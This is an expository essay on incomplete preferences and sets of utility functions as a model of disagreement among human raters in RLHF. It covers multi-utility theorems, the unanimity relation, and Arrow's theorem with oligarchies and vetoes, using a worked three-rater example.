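# Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions as a model of disagreement among raters

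## Incomplete preferences, utility functions and raters

An incomplete preference ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Decision theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, and a single utility function, which gives each option a number, can then represent the whole ranking. Completeness is harder to assume when several people judge the same options. If two of them prefer one option and a third prefers another, the three share no verdict on that pair. One cautious way to describe the group's view is to keep only the verdicts that everyone shares. This gives an incomplete preference, which can be represented by a set of utility functions, one for each person.

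The problem arises in practice when developers train AI systems on the judgments of raters, people who compare a system's answers and mark the better one. The developers have to decide what to do when the raters disagree.

### Preferences, utility functions and lotteries

A preference relation records which options someone judges at least as good as which others. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x is better than y. If both hold, x and y are equally good. If neither holds, they are incomparable. A preference relation is complete if it has no incomparable pairs, and transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.

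The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Someone swaps A for B, then B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A, each time following their own preferences. They end up with A again and a dollar less.

A utility function u represents a preference if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. With finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the preference is complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a single function ranks every pair and cannot represent two options as incomparable.

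So far the numbers only rank the options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries, which are probability distributions over options, to give meaning to the distances between the numbers. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok has utility 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4. This is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each option's utility times its probability.

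Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference over lotteries ranks them by expected utility exactly when it satisfies four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if the first of three lotteries is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
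3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, mixing both in the same proportion with any third option does not change that.

The preference determines the utility function except for its zero point and unit. Multiplying every value by 2, or adding 5 to every value, gives another function that represents the same preference. Preferences alone therefore don't determine how one person's 10 compares with another person's 10, which matters when adding their scores.

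### Doubts about completeness

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that it, like other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real people, but unlike them, he also found it hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and cannot reach an honest verdict, and others are too complex for intuition. People also often have rough preferences without exact ones. Aumann imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but reverses that preference when the odds are swapped. Completeness and continuity together imply that this person is indifferent at some exact probability in between, but Aumann saw nothing irrational in declining to name one.

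The strength of the doubt depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat it as a summary of choices, which makes completeness almost automatic, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice, and a person can lack a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, and it is doubtful that everyone has, or ought to have, a ranking of these outcomes. Many philosophers therefore hold that rationality does not require completeness. Most decision theorists still follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring something weaker, which is that the gaps can be filled without violating transitivity or any other rational requirement.

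### Incomparable and equally good

Being unable to rank two options is different from judging them equal, although people who cannot rank them often call them "about equal". If someone judges two options equal, a small improvement to one will make them prefer it, but someone who cannot rank the options may still be unable to after the improvement.

Suppose x and y are equally good, and let x⁺ be a slightly better version of x. Then x⁺ ≽ x and x ≽ y, so transitivity gives x⁺ ≽ y. If y ≽ x⁺ also held, then together with x ≽ y it would give x ≽ x⁺, which contradicts the assumption that x⁺ is better than x. So x⁺ is better than y. Therefore, if neither x nor y is better than the other, and x⁺ is still not better than y, then x and y are incomparable rather than equally good.

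The standard case comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the career as a clarinettist, and that seems wrong. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. The version about preferences is older. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

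Not everyone accepts the conclusion. One career may in fact be better, and the person may not know enough to see it. Or "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that one of the ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) defends this second objection, arguing that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. Chang thinks that such options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". By the definitions above, they would still count as incomparable, since neither is at least as good as the other.

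These disputes concern a single person's judgment. A divided group is a simpler case, because each member can have a complete ranking, and gaps in the group's ranking then come only from combining the individual rankings.

### Where raters come in

Raters do much of their work for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. When more than one rater has judged the same output, the developers aggregate the judgments, for instance by majority rule. The developers then use the results to build a reward model, a function that can score any output of the language model. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

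The standard practice is to fit one reward function to all raters' answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, ranked four to nine responses at a time, and that the researchers trained a single reward model on the resulting comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats raters as interchangeable. When two raters disagree, the method treats their answers as noisy measurements of one shared truth, and the fitted function settles the disagreement even though nobody chose a rule for resolving it.

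Some of the disagreement among raters is lost before any fitting starts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters could not answer "equally good", and they could not answer "cannot decide". Their only alternative to a score was to reject both responses as invalid, which removed the pair. For every other pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number.

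Some of those averages round to zero, and the dataset lists them as ties. But no rater could enter a tie. Given the filter, a zero can arise in only one way: two raters found one response slightly better and the third found the other slightly better. A disagreement has turned into an equality. (Wang and colleagues leave these pairs out when they train their reward models.)

An older experiment did let people mark the difference. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and could pick one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split between the clips and excluded pairs that the person couldn't compare.

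Incompleteness can therefore arise because raters with clear views disagree with one another or because a single rater can't decide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the usual pipeline: each person has a preference about a response, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Disagreement between raters casts doubt on the assumption about aggregation, while indecision, which psychologists and economists have also studied in experiments, casts doubt on the assumption that each person has a preference.

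*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) gives an example that applies to both sources of incompleteness. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportion, and nine of fifteen draws so far came up black. A person might happily take a bet that pays $15 on black and costs $10 on white, but have no settled preference about the same bet at 100,000 times the stakes. A group whose two leading experts agree on the proportion of black balls, while the wider community disagrees widely, could also reasonably form a preference about the small bet and none about the large one. The example violates independence as well as completeness. Under independence, anyone who prefers the small bet to no bet must also prefer the large one, so the traditional models, which give up completeness but keep independence, cannot reproduce it.

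Whether a disagreement is worth preserving depends on the raters' role. On Coyne's account, raters who extend the developers' own standard to new cases are all trying to apply that one standard, so developers can reasonably treat a dissenting answer as noise. When the raters are evidence of what a community thinks, developers are trying to estimate the spread of opinion itself. An incomplete joint preference makes most sense in the community case.

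### Three raters and four answers

Suppose three raters score four answers to the same prompt.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If these scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they show more than how each rater ranks the options. Rater 1 gives A a 10, B a 0 and C a 4, and would then be indifferent between C and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B.

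The unanimity relation, also called the Pareto relation, is the group preference that ranks x at least as high as y only when every rater does. Four answers make six pairs:

| Pair | Rater 1 prefers | Rater 2 prefers | Rater 3 prefers | Joint preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | unranked |
| A and C | A | C | A | unranked |
| A and D | A | D | A | unranked |
| B and C | C | B | C | unranked |
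| B and D | D | B | D | unranked |
| C and D | C | C | C | C over D |

The raters agree only on C over D. Raters 1 and 3 put the answers in the same order (A, C, D, B), so the other five pairs are unranked only because rater 2 disagrees. The obvious objection to the unanimity relation is that one dissenter can leave so many pairs unranked.

Methods that produce a single complete ranking must favor some raters over others where they disagree. Majority voting on each pair gives A, C, D, B, which is the order that raters 1 and 3 share. Adding the scores gives A 17, C 12, B 11 and D 9, which puts B above D. Doubling all of rater 2's scores doesn't change rater 2's preferences, but the totals become B 21, A 17, C 16 and D 12, which puts B first. C stays above D in all three rankings.

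The small-improvement test also applies to the table. The group ranks neither A nor D above the other. Every rater prefers C to D, so if A and D were equally good, the group would have to rank C above A. It does not, because raters 1 and 3 prefer A to C. A and D are therefore incomparable, and neither vagueness nor missing information can explain this, since the table gives every score. In real data, such a pair might be filtered out. The filter that Wang and colleagues used would probably discard the comparison of A with B, on which raters 1 and 2 are at opposite ends of the scale.

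No single utility function can represent this joint preference, but the three rows of the table together can, because x is at least as good as y exactly when every row gives x at least as high a score. Such a set of functions is called a multi-utility representation. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that incomplete preferences over lotteries also have one if they satisfy the other standard axioms.

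## Representing an incomplete preference by a set of utility functions

In the example, three sets of scores produced the joint preference. Conversely, any incomplete preference over finitely many options that satisfies a few axioms can be produced by some set of utility functions. Many different sets produce the same preference, though, and they can differ in how many people hold each view.

### Plain rankings

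We start with rankings that involve no lotteries or ties. A partial order is a transitive preference in which no two different options are equally good, although some may be incomparable. A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ranking that keeps every comparison in the partial order and adds the missing ones. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has a linear extension.

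For finitely many options, the proof completes the preference one incomparable pair at a time. Take two incomparable options x and y and place x above y. By transitivity, any option a that is at least as good as x must then go above any option b that y is at least as good as. This could contradict the existing preference only if b were already at least as good as a. But then y ≽ b ≽ a ≽ x, so y would already be at least as good as x, and the two would be comparable. The addition therefore causes no contradiction, and repeating it makes every pair comparable.

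If a partial order leaves x and y incomparable, some of its linear extensions place x above y and others place y above x. The comparisons that all linear extensions share are therefore exactly those of the partial order. In 1941 Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly those of the order.

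For raters, this means that any transitive pattern of agreement could have come from a panel of people with complete rankings, and the dimension is the size of the smallest such panel. Only an intransitive pattern can count against the unanimity model, because if transitive raters all put x over y and y over z, they all put x over z.

The joint preference in the example ranks only C over D. Of the 24 strict rankings of four answers, half place C above D, so the preference has twelve linear extensions. Two of them are enough to represent it, because the rankings A, C, D, B and B, C, D, A disagree on every pair except C and D. These are the rankings of raters 1 and 2, so the dimension is two and rater 3's ranking is not needed.

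Some patterns need a much larger panel. Suppose there are answers a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, and the raters agree only that each b is better than every a except the one with its own number. For each number i, some rater must rank aᵢ above bᵢ, since otherwise everyone would agree on that pair too. No rater can do this for two numbers, say 1 and 2, because they would have to rank a₁ above b₁, b₁ above a₂, a₂ above b₂ and b₂ above a₁, which is circular. The pattern therefore needs n raters. A computer can quickly check whether two raters are enough for a given pattern, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

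Preferences with ties can be represented in much the same way. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) reports that Efe Ok studied multi-utility representations in 2002, and that Özgür Evren and Ok proved in 2011 that every reflexive and transitive preference has one. (Reflexive means that every option is at least as good as itself.) One such representation has a function for each option z, equal to 1 on every option at least as good as z and 0 on the rest. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every z that y is at least as good as, so no function gives x a lower value than y. If x ≽ y fails, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0.

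In the example, this produces four functions. The functions for A, B and C each assign 1 only to their own answer, and the function for D assigns 1 to both C and D. Each function could be the vote of a rater who accepts some answers and rejects others. The same joint preference can come from two raters who rank the answers, three who score them, or four who accept or reject them.

### Lotteries and the expected multi-utility theorem

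Rater 3 was redundant only because plain rankings ignore how far apart the scores are. Suppose a lottery gives a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of B. Its expected score is 4.5 for rater 1 and 5.5 for rater 2, so both prefer it to C, which everyone scores at 4. Rater 3's expected score is 0.45 · 7 + 0.55 · 1 = 3.7, so rater 3 prefers C. The joint preference of raters 1 and 2 would rank the lottery above C, but adding rater 3 leaves the two unranked.

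Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the main theorem for finitely many options and credit it to Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*, and to Dubra and colleagues. The theorem keeps transitivity from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and replaces completeness with reflexivity. Independence works in both directions, so p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for any lottery r and any weight α strictly between 0 and 1. Continuity now requires that, for any lotteries p, q, r and s, the weights α for which αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αr + (1 − α)s form a closed set, which means that if the preference holds for weights approaching a limit, it also holds at the limit.

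A preference over lotteries satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a nonempty set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q  ⇔  Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Each sum runs over all options x, so it is an expected utility. The set U is an expected multi-utility representation of the preference, which is complete exactly when a single function is enough to represent it.

The old form of continuity requires a lottery between the best and worst options that is exactly as good as the middle one, and a group may have no such lottery. Suppose two raters both score the best option 10 and the worst 0, but one scores a middle option 3 and the other 6. The first finds the middle option exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best option and otherwise the worst. The second finds it as good as a 60% chance, so no single lottery between the best and worst is equivalent for both.

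Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined a utility made up of several numbers instead of one but did not develop the idea, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021).

### The proof for finitely many options

One can easily check that any preference with such a representation satisfies the axioms. The converse is harder to prove, because we have to start from a preference that satisfies the axioms and find a set of utility functions that represents it.

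The proof uses differences between lotteries. A lottery over n options is a list of n probabilities, so the difference p − q between two lotteries is a list of n numbers that sum to zero. With the answers in the order A, B, C, D, the lottery that gives C for certain minus the lottery that gives D for certain is (0, 0, 1, −1).

Independence implies that whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference p − q. Suppose p ≽ q, and let p′ and q′ be lotteries with p′ − q′ = p − q. Mixing p and q half and half with q′ gives ½p + ½q′ ≽ ½q + ½q′. Since p + q′ = p′ + q, the left side equals ½p′ + ½q. Both sides now contain ½q, and independence lets us remove it, which leaves p′ ≽ q′. The size of the difference doesn't matter either, because mixing p and q with a third lottery shrinks their difference without changing the preference.

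The whole preference therefore fits into one set of favourable differences,

K = {λ(p − q) : λ > 0 and p ≽ q},

and p ≽ q holds exactly when p − q is in K. This set has a simple shape:

- K is a cone. It contains every positive multiple of each of its members, and by reflexivity it contains zero.
- K is convex. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then two uses of independence give ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r ≽ ½q + ½s. By transitivity the first mixture is at least as good as the last, and their difference is half the sum of p − q and r − s. So K contains the sum of any two of its members.
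- K is closed, which means that it includes its own boundary. This follows from continuity when there are finitely many options.

The utility functions come from the dual cone of K, which is

K* = {u : Σ k(x)u(x) ≥ 0 for every k in K}.

K* contains every utility function that gives each favourable difference a nonnegative value. If p ≽ q, then p − q is in K, so every u in K* gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. If p ≽ q fails, then p − q lies outside K. Because K is a closed convex cone, the separating hyperplane theorem provides a flat surface through the origin with all of K on one side and p − q strictly on the other. The equation of that surface has one coefficient for each option, so its coefficients form a utility function. This function belongs to K* and gives p a lower expected utility than q. K* therefore represents the preference.

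With four answers, the differences fill a three-dimensional space. Each rater's favourable differences lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and the joint preference keeps the region K on the favourable side of all three planes. K is a wedge with three faces, like the corner of a room. The difference (0, 0, 1, −1) lies inside K, since every rater gives it the value 4 − 3 = 1. Getting A instead of C is the difference (1, 0, −1, 0), which has the values 6, −4 and 3. Only rater 2's function gives this difference a negative value and so separates it from K.

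A finite list of options doesn't guarantee a finite set of utility functions. In three dimensions a cone can be round, like an ice-cream cone, and forming a round cone requires intersecting infinitely many half-spaces. A finite panel always produces a flat-sided cone, so it could not produce such a preference. Danan and colleagues mention that Juan Dubra and Ok found a further axiom that excludes these cases.

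*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds a similar cone for plain rankings, without lotteries. In the example, its only generator is the difference between C and D, so the dual cone contains every function with u(C) ≥ u(D), whatever its values for A and B. The comparisons on which all raters agree thus give only one inequality for the four answers, although the raters' scores contain much more information. For finitely many options, the dual cone is always the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities, which linear programming can handle.

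### Aumann's one-way function

In 1962, Aumann had asked for a weaker representation. He looked for a single utility function u that gives lottery p a higher expected utility than lottery q if p is better, and the same expected utility if they are equally good. He put no condition on incomparable lotteries, so the preference cannot be recovered from u.

The sum of the three raters' scores is such a function. It preserves every ranking in the joint preference, since a lottery that is at least as good for all three raters and better for at least one has a higher total. But the sum also ranks A over C and C over B, and neither ranking is in the joint preference. Doubling rater 2's scores before summing gives another one-way function, which ranks B first. The joint preference gives no basis for choosing between the two functions.

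A one-way function is still useful for making a choice, because a lottery that maximizes it is never worse than another available lottery (Evren, *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, 2012). But it is of little use for finding out where the group is undecided, because equal values can mean either that two options are equally good or that they are incomparable (Gorno and Monteiro, *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, 2021). For example, if rater 2's scores count 1.6 times as much as the others', A and B both total 17, although the group does not regard them as equally good.

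They also determine when a one-way function exists for plain comparisons, even if these are not transitive. If there are countably many options (finitely many, or as many as the whole numbers), such a function exists exactly when no chain of recorded comparisons that includes a strict preference leads from an option back to itself. The unanimous verdicts of transitive raters never form such a chain, so a single reward function can always respect all of them, but it will also rank pairs on which the raters disagree.

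Evren shows that a multi-utility representation often has members that are not one-way functions. For example, rater 1 gives a value of 3 both to D and to a lottery with a 25% chance of B and a 75% chance of C. Rater 2 values the lottery at 5.5 and rater 3 at 3.25, so the group prefers it to D. Rater 1's function ties two options that the joint preference ranks strictly, so someone who maximized that function alone might pick D.

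This can be fixed by adding to each rater's function a small positive multiple ε of the sum of all the scores, and using every positive value of ε, however small. Each new function is one-way, and together they represent the same preference. But the new set is infinite and leaves out its limit points, which are the raters' original functions. Evren proves that, under the continuity axiom above, something like this is unavoidable for any preference that ranks some pairs strictly and leaves others incomparable. To get a compact set of only one-way functions, he replaces that axiom with one under which a strict preference still holds after any small enough change in the lotteries.

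### What the set fixes, and what it leaves open

In ordinary expected utility theory, the preference fixes the utility function except for its zero point and unit. An incomplete preference determines less about the set of utility functions that represents it. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same dual cone K*. The cone generated by a set U consists of all sums of nonnegative multiples of its functions, plus any constant, together with the limits of these sums. Danan and colleagues state this result for finitely many options, and McCarthy and colleagues prove a general version.

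The preference therefore determines the set of utility functions only up to rescaling, added constants and convex hull. The preference stays the same if we multiply one of the functions by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include or remove a weighted average of the others.

Each utility function can be rescaled separately without changing the preference that the set represents, so different people's scores don't need a common unit. Doubling rater 2's scores changed the order of the totals, but it doesn't change this preference. This is an advantage of the model for anyone who doubts that one person's 10 can be compared with another's.

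A drawback of being free to add averages is that we cannot tell from the joint preference whether the panel includes a moderate rater. Suppose a fourth rater scores the answers 5, 5, 4, 3, which is the average of rater 1's and rater 2's scores. Whenever raters 1 and 2 both find one lottery at least as good as another, rater 4 does too, so adding rater 4 does not change the joint preference. Yet rater 4 is the only rater who considers A and B equally good.

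If a thousand copies of rater 1 join the original three, 1,002 of the 1,003 raters prefer A to B, but the joint preference still leaves A and B unranked. So the set records which views are present, not how many people hold them. Strictly, it records only the extreme views, because the joint preference is the same whether or not anyone holds the views in between.

Rater 2 is now one dissenter among 1,003 raters instead of three, but still blocks the same five verdicts. Adding a rater can remove verdicts from the joint preference but never add one, so a panel that keeps recruiting people with unusual views will end up agreeing on very little. A rater who answers at random can block a verdict just as easily as one who reads every answer carefully. This is a serious weakness if the model is meant to describe a population. Recording how many raters hold each view requires a distribution over utility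 functions, not just a set of them.

The theorem also does not specify whether the functions belong to different people. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes the set in Dubra and colleagues' theorem as the possible future tastes of one person who is unsure about them. He also mentions decision makers made up of several agents, and a car buyer who weighs price against safety and style. Evren compares the same kind of set to a coalition whose members follow the Pareto rule. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, attribute incomplete preferences to both individuals and coalitions. The mathematics is the same in each case, so we cannot tell from an incomplete preference alone whether it came from one undecided rater or several decided ones.

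### Infinitely many options

For plain rankings, the representation by functions with values 0 and 1 works however many options there are, but for lotteries the number of options matters. Dubra and colleagues had left open whether their theorem holds for every set of options when each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. Leonetti showed that it holds if the set of options is countable and fails if it is uncountable. The set of finite texts in a finite alphabet is countable, so the theorem covers all the answers a language model could write, as long as each lottery involves only finitely many of them.

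The argument breaks down at the step of separating K from a point outside it. McCarthy and colleagues give an example adapted from the mathematician Victor Klee. Take one difference b₀ and uncountably many other, independent differences. For every finite group of m of the others, let b₀ plus 1/m² times the group's sum be favourable. The only other favourable differences are those obtained from these by adding and rescaling. Then b₀ alone is not favourable, since every favourable difference other than zero includes some of the differences besides b₀. The preference nevertheless satisfies independence and the continuity axiom.

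Suppose some utility function gave b₀ the value −1 and every favourable difference a value of at least zero. Each of the other differences has a finite value, and there are uncountably many of them, so infinitely many must have values below some common bound N. A group of m of these contributes at most mN/m² = N/m, which is less than 1 once m is large enough. The favourable difference built from that group then has a negative value, which contradicts the assumption. Every utility function that respects the preference therefore gives b₀ a value of at least zero, but the preference does not count b₀ as favourable, so no set of utility functions can represent the preference.

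The argument fails if there are only countably many other differences, because a function could give them the values 2, 4, 6 and so on. Any m of these values add up to at least m(m + 1), so their contribution is always more than 1, and the function separates b₀ from the cone.

The theorem holds for uncountable sets under stronger assumptions. Dubra and colleagues proved it for options that form a compact metric space, such as the points of a closed interval. They used continuous utility functions and a stronger continuity axiom: if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. McCarthy and colleagues instead keep the weaker continuity axiom and add a condition called countable domination. It requires a countable list of favourable pairs such that the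 difference in value within any other favourable pair is at most a finite multiple of the difference within some pair on the list.

These failures have little bearing on actual panels, because the raters' own utility functions already represent the panel's preference. The counterexamples matter to someone who has only the preference and wants to infer that a panel could have produced it.

### Preferences that are not transitive

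All these representations produce transitive preferences, but records of raters' comparisons are often not transitive because nobody has judged every answer. Suppose one rater sees only x and y and prefers x, another sees only y and z and prefers y, and nobody compares x with z. The record then has x over y and y over z, but x and z are unranked.

Bosi and colleagues allow for this by using partial functions, which assign values to only some options. On their definition, x is at least as good as y when at least one function covers both options and every function that covers both gives x at least as high a value as y. Two partial functions reproduce the record of x, y and z. In the example with four answers, one partial function that covers only C and D is enough, whereas a representation by ordinary functions needs at least two. But "incomparable" now includes both pairs on which raters disagree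 and pairs that nobody has compared, and someone who wants to know whether more ratings would help has to distinguish the two.

Leonetti drops both transitivity and continuity for preferences over lotteries. A preference that satisfies only reflexivity and independence can be represented by a family of sets of utility functions, where lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when every set contains at least one function that gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. If each set contains one rater's function, the preference is the unanimity relation. With three raters, if the sets are the three possible pairs of their functions, the preference is majority rule, because every pair includes a rater who finds p at least as good as q exactly when at least two of the three raters do.

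Unlike the unanimity relation, majority rule depends on how many raters hold each preference, so adding a thousand copies of rater 1 would make that rater's preferences decide every comparison. But majority rule can also produce a cycle, with p better than q, q better than r and r better than p, which leaves the group with no best option among the three.

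## Arrow's theorem when the group ranking may be incomplete

Majority rule can produce a cycle. More generally, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions and always produce a complete and transitive group ranking. A rule can meet those conditions if the group ranking must still be transitive but may leave pairs unranked. If such a rule also treats raters equally, it gives every rater a veto.

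### Arrow's conditions

In Arrow's setting, each rater has a complete and transitive ranking, and a rule turns these rankings into one joint preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings.
2. Social ordering: the joint preference is always complete and transitive.
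3. Weak Pareto: if every rater prefers x to y, the joint preference ranks x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the joint verdict on x and y depends only on how the raters compare x with y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose strict preferences the joint preference always follows.

With at least three options and a finite panel of two or more raters, no rule meets all five.

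Adding up scores violates independence. In the running example, doubling rater 2's scores moved B's total above A's, although nobody's preference between the two had changed. Arrow would have refused to use the scores anyway, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, explains that scores without a common unit don't help. Such scores show how strong a preference is only by comparison with a third option, which independence rules out.

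The unanimity relation meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness. It is defined for any combination of rankings, and it is transitive because the raters' own rankings are. It ranks x above y whenever every rater prefers x, and how it ranks x and y depends only on how the raters compare those two. No rater is a dictator, because x is not ranked above y if any other rater prefers y.

### The oligarchy theorem

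Weymark kept unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, but required only that the joint preference be reflexive and transitive. He proved that there is then exactly one set of raters, which he calls an oligarchy, with two powers:

- If all members prefer x to y, the joint preference ranks x above y, whatever the other raters think.
- If any member prefers x to y, the joint preference does not rank y at least as high as x.

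A pair therefore stays unranked if two members have opposite preferences about it. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member, and under the unanimity relation everyone is a member. An oligarchy can also have several members without including everyone. If only raters 1 and 3 were members in the example, the joint preference would be the complete ranking A, C, D, B, because those two agree and rater 2's preferences would not count.

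The theorem does not fully determine the group ranking when a member of the oligarchy is indifferent. In *Arrovian juntas*, Eisermann (2018) classifies all the possible rules. In one example, raters 1 and 2 decide together. If rater 2 is indifferent, rater 1 decides alone, but if rater 1 is indifferent, raters 2 and 3 have to agree. Eisermann also lets the raters' own rankings be incomplete, and a member of the oligarchy can then block a verdict just by being undecided.

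### Why there must be an oligarchy

A set of raters is decisive if, for any options x and y, the joint preference ranks x above y whenever all members of the set prefer x to y. In the proof, we look for the smallest decisive set.

A set of raters that prevails against everyone else on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. Suppose the joint preference ranks x above y when everyone in a set G prefers x and everyone else prefers y. Take a third option z. Let the members of G rank the options x, y, z, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. The joint preference still has x above y, and it has y above z by weak Pareto, so by transitivity it has x above z. The raters outside G could have ranked x and z either way, so by independence the joint preference has x above z whenever everyone in G does. Similar steps extend this to every pair.

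Now suppose two sets G and H are both decisive, and the raters have these rankings:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | x, y, z |
| In G only | z, x, y |
| In H only | y, z, x |
| In neither | z, y, x |

Everyone in G prefers x to y, and everyone in H prefers y to z, so the joint preference ranks x above z. Only the raters in both sets prefer x to z, and everyone else prefers z to x, so the overlap of G and H is decisive too. The overlap can't be empty, because then everyone would prefer z to x, and ranking x above z would violate weak Pareto.

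The set of all raters is decisive by weak Pareto, and a decisive set stays decisive when more raters join it. Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties a filter. With finitely many raters, the overlap K of all the decisive sets is itself decisive, so K is the smallest decisive set.

It remains to show that each member of K has a veto. Suppose some members of K prefer x to y, but the joint preference ranks y at least as high as x. Place another option w in the rankings as follows, without changing how anyone compares x with y. The members of K who prefer x to y rank the options x, w, y. The other members of K put w below both x and y, and everyone outside K puts w above y. All of K now prefers x to w, so the joint preference ranks x above w and, by transitivity, y above w. But only the members of K who do not prefer x to y prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. Since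 the joint preference agrees with these members against everyone else, they form a decisive set smaller than K, which is impossible.

This proof does not use completeness. If we also require the joint preference to be complete, K can have only one member, who is Arrow's dictator. If K had two members, they could disagree about x and y, and a complete joint preference would have to rank one option at least as high as the other, overriding one member's veto.

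### Equal treatment gives everyone a veto

If we also require anonymity, the result must stay the same when raters swap rankings. The oligarchy then can't include some raters and exclude others, so it includes everyone. Weymark adds the strong Pareto principle, which requires the joint preference to rank x at least as high as y when every rater does, and strictly higher if at least one rater prefers x to y. The only rule that meets both conditions, along with transitivity and Arrow's remaining conditions, is the unanimity relation, which gives every rater a veto.

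A larger oligarchy shares power more widely but tends to rank fewer pairs. Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, requires only that at least one pair be comparable in every case, and finds that no acceptable rule can guarantee even this. Under Weymark's conditions, if two members of an oligarchy rank all the options in opposite orders, every pair is unranked, so only a dictatorship can guarantee a comparable pair.

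Ten years before Weymark, Fishburn (1974), in *Impossibility Theorems without the Social Completeness Axiom*, relaxed completeness differently, by fixing in advance which pairs the rule must rank. Suppose the options fall into two sets of at least two each, and the rule only has to rank pairs with one option from each set. An Arrow-type impossibility still follows. This would apply to a developer who wants to compare every answer from an old model with every answer from a new one, but doesn't care how answers from the same model compare.

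### Unranked or equally good

The economist Amartya Sen has long defended rankings with gaps. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the historic city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may think as thoroughly as possible and still be unable to rank the two outcomes, yet be certain that losing Nineveh is less bad than losing the whole of Syria. Sen calls a gap assertive if it remains once the reasoning is finished, and tentative if more information or thought might close it. On a panel, a firm disagreement between well-informed raters would be an assertive gap, and a pair of options that nobody has compared yet would be a tentative one.

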